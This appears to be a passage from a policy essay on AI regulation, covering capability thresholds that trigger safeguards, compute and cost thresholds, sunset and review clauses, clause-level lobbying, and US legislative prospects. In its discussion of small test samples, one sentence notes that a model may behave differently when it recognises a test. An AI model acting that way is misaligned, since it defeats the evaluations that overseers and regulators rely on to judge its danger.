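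A trigger works only if it is tied to the right event. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from April 2026. In a simulated cyberattack, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability as high, which triggered the safeguards it had promised for that level. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 but triggered no protocol, because Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking. Anthropic could still take precautions voluntarily. With ten attempts each, the gap between the models' scores may be partly luck, but only OpenAI's policy tied safeguards to a level of hacking ability.

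Small samples also make the trigger unreliable. If a rule applies to models that succeed in at least 3 of 10 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 30% will escape it 38% of the time. A developer could also run fewer tests or choose easier ones to report, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025 several developers said they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. A rule that requires proof of danger would not apply in that situation, but requiring developers to disprove the danger might bring every new model under the rule.

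Lawmakers often use computing power as the trigger for regulation because it is easier to measure than danger. But a computing threshold can go out of date, as can a cost threshold like the $100 million in SB 1047. A few months after that bill was vetoed, according to *Radical Optionality*, the Chinese company DeepSeek reached the frontier with a model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the thresholds also ignore *inference*, the computation a model uses when it answers. A developer can let a model work longer on each problem, which can make it more capable without increasing its training compute.

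Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds for process rules, since a mistake usually means that some company fills in a form unnecessarily. A mistake would be much more serious if the threshold decided which models a company may release. An agency can update a threshold faster than a legislature can, but then unelected officials decide whom the law covers. A compromise is to let the agency change the number within limits the statute sets.

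### Expiry dates and reviews

A sunset clause limits how long a mistake can last, because the rule ends unless legislators vote to renew it. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier, the critic of the RAISE Act, recommends such clauses for AI laws. He admits that legislators may use the promise of a later review to win over opponents and then renew the law without seriously reviewing it. Companies may also delay spending on compliance with a rule that might soon expire.

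Two American cases show how differently temporary laws can end. In 2001 Congress gave sixteen surveillance powers an expiry date, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. In 1994 it banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban expire. In each case, the better-organised side got what it wanted. These are only two cases, but Stigler's theory predicts the same outcome.

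If he is right, a sunset clause may remove the wrong rules. Suppose a legislature has five good rules that each do 1 point of good a year and five captured ones that each do 1 point of harm. When all ten expire, legislators renew four of the captured rules and only three of the good ones, because the captured rules have richer defenders. The net benefit falls from 0 to −1 points a year. A rule against AI catastrophe benefits almost everybody slightly and burdens a few wealthy companies a lot, so it might not be renewed. Its supporters could ask for automatic renewal if an independent body finds that the rule is working.

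A review date is milder, since the rule stays in force whatever the review finds. Frazier reports that nine federal agencies analysed more than 1,300 rules between 2001 and 2006 and changed very little. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies had revised, clarified or removed text 90% of the time. Frazier takes the 90% as a sign that rules often need reform, but that conclusion is hard to draw because agencies may have reviewed the rules they already wanted to change, and a clarification can be trivial. Aldy's advice to plan the evaluation while writing the rule applies to AI laws too.

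Frazier also suggests *sunrise clauses*, which delay a law until its regulator is ready to enforce it. California's privacy agency missed its deadlines for writing rules, and a court had to postpone the rules. Requiring the agency to hire enough technical staff first might have prevented this. But such a requirement would also let opponents block a law indefinitely by refusing to pay for the staff.

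### Removing one bad clause

The 2023 commenter conceded that people could perhaps lobby against particular destructive policies. Such lobbying happened on a large scale in 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation as part of a tax and spending bill. Opponents included governors, attorneys general and child-safety groups. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and the rest of the bill became law.

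Opposing a clause requires less agreement than writing one, because the opponents do not have to agree on an alternative. If the clause is a small part of a bill, opposing it also has little effect on the bill's chance of passing. In this case, the result was still more regulation, because states could continue to pass AI laws. Whether the campaign helped depends on the quality of those laws.

Fighting a specific provision fails when outsiders never see the text, as in the private negotiations over AI models in 2026. It can also damage a bill that depended on the provision. For example, deleting a developer's duties can leave the kind of weak rule that backfires in Laufer's model. Companies use the same tactic. The people who got audits removed from SB 53 were fighting a provision they thought was bad.

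### The chances of success

There is encouraging evidence that advocates can change single clauses, but much less evidence that they can change whole laws. Safety groups got disclosure requirements into California law but lost the audit requirement, which Illinois later adopted. Larger changes usually had help from someone with more authority, such as a governor or an expert committee. Nobody has counted the amendments that advocates proposed but failed to get, so these cases don't show how often advocates succeed.

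More regulation is very likely in the United States, but strict federal regulation is not. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate, despite President Trump's opposition to binding rules. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which he doesn't expect at the current level of concern. He sees better prospects for measures that both parties already like, such as protecting models from theft and enforcing controls on chip exports. There may also be enough support for whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Congress could fund the government's AI testing body through a spending or defence bill that the president would find hard to veto. It could also question company staff under oath without passing a bill.

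The rules with the best chance of passing are mostly information duties and narrow provisions, which are also among those that would do the least harm if they turned out to be mistaken. This favours targeted action over general support for now. The case for inaction is also weaker because the harsh federal licensing its supporters fear isn't close to becoming law.

A serious accident could change the politics of AI regulation within days. Wiblin expects willingness to act to become 10 or 100 times greater, with many more legislators involved who know little about AI and a furious public that might welcome interference with AI companies for its own sake. He predicts that the slogan will be "ban superintelligence", and urges people to draft good legislation before they need it. The drug law of 1962 supports his advice. When thalidomide alarmed the public, the bill Congress had ready was Kefauver's,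 which was not mainly about drug safety.
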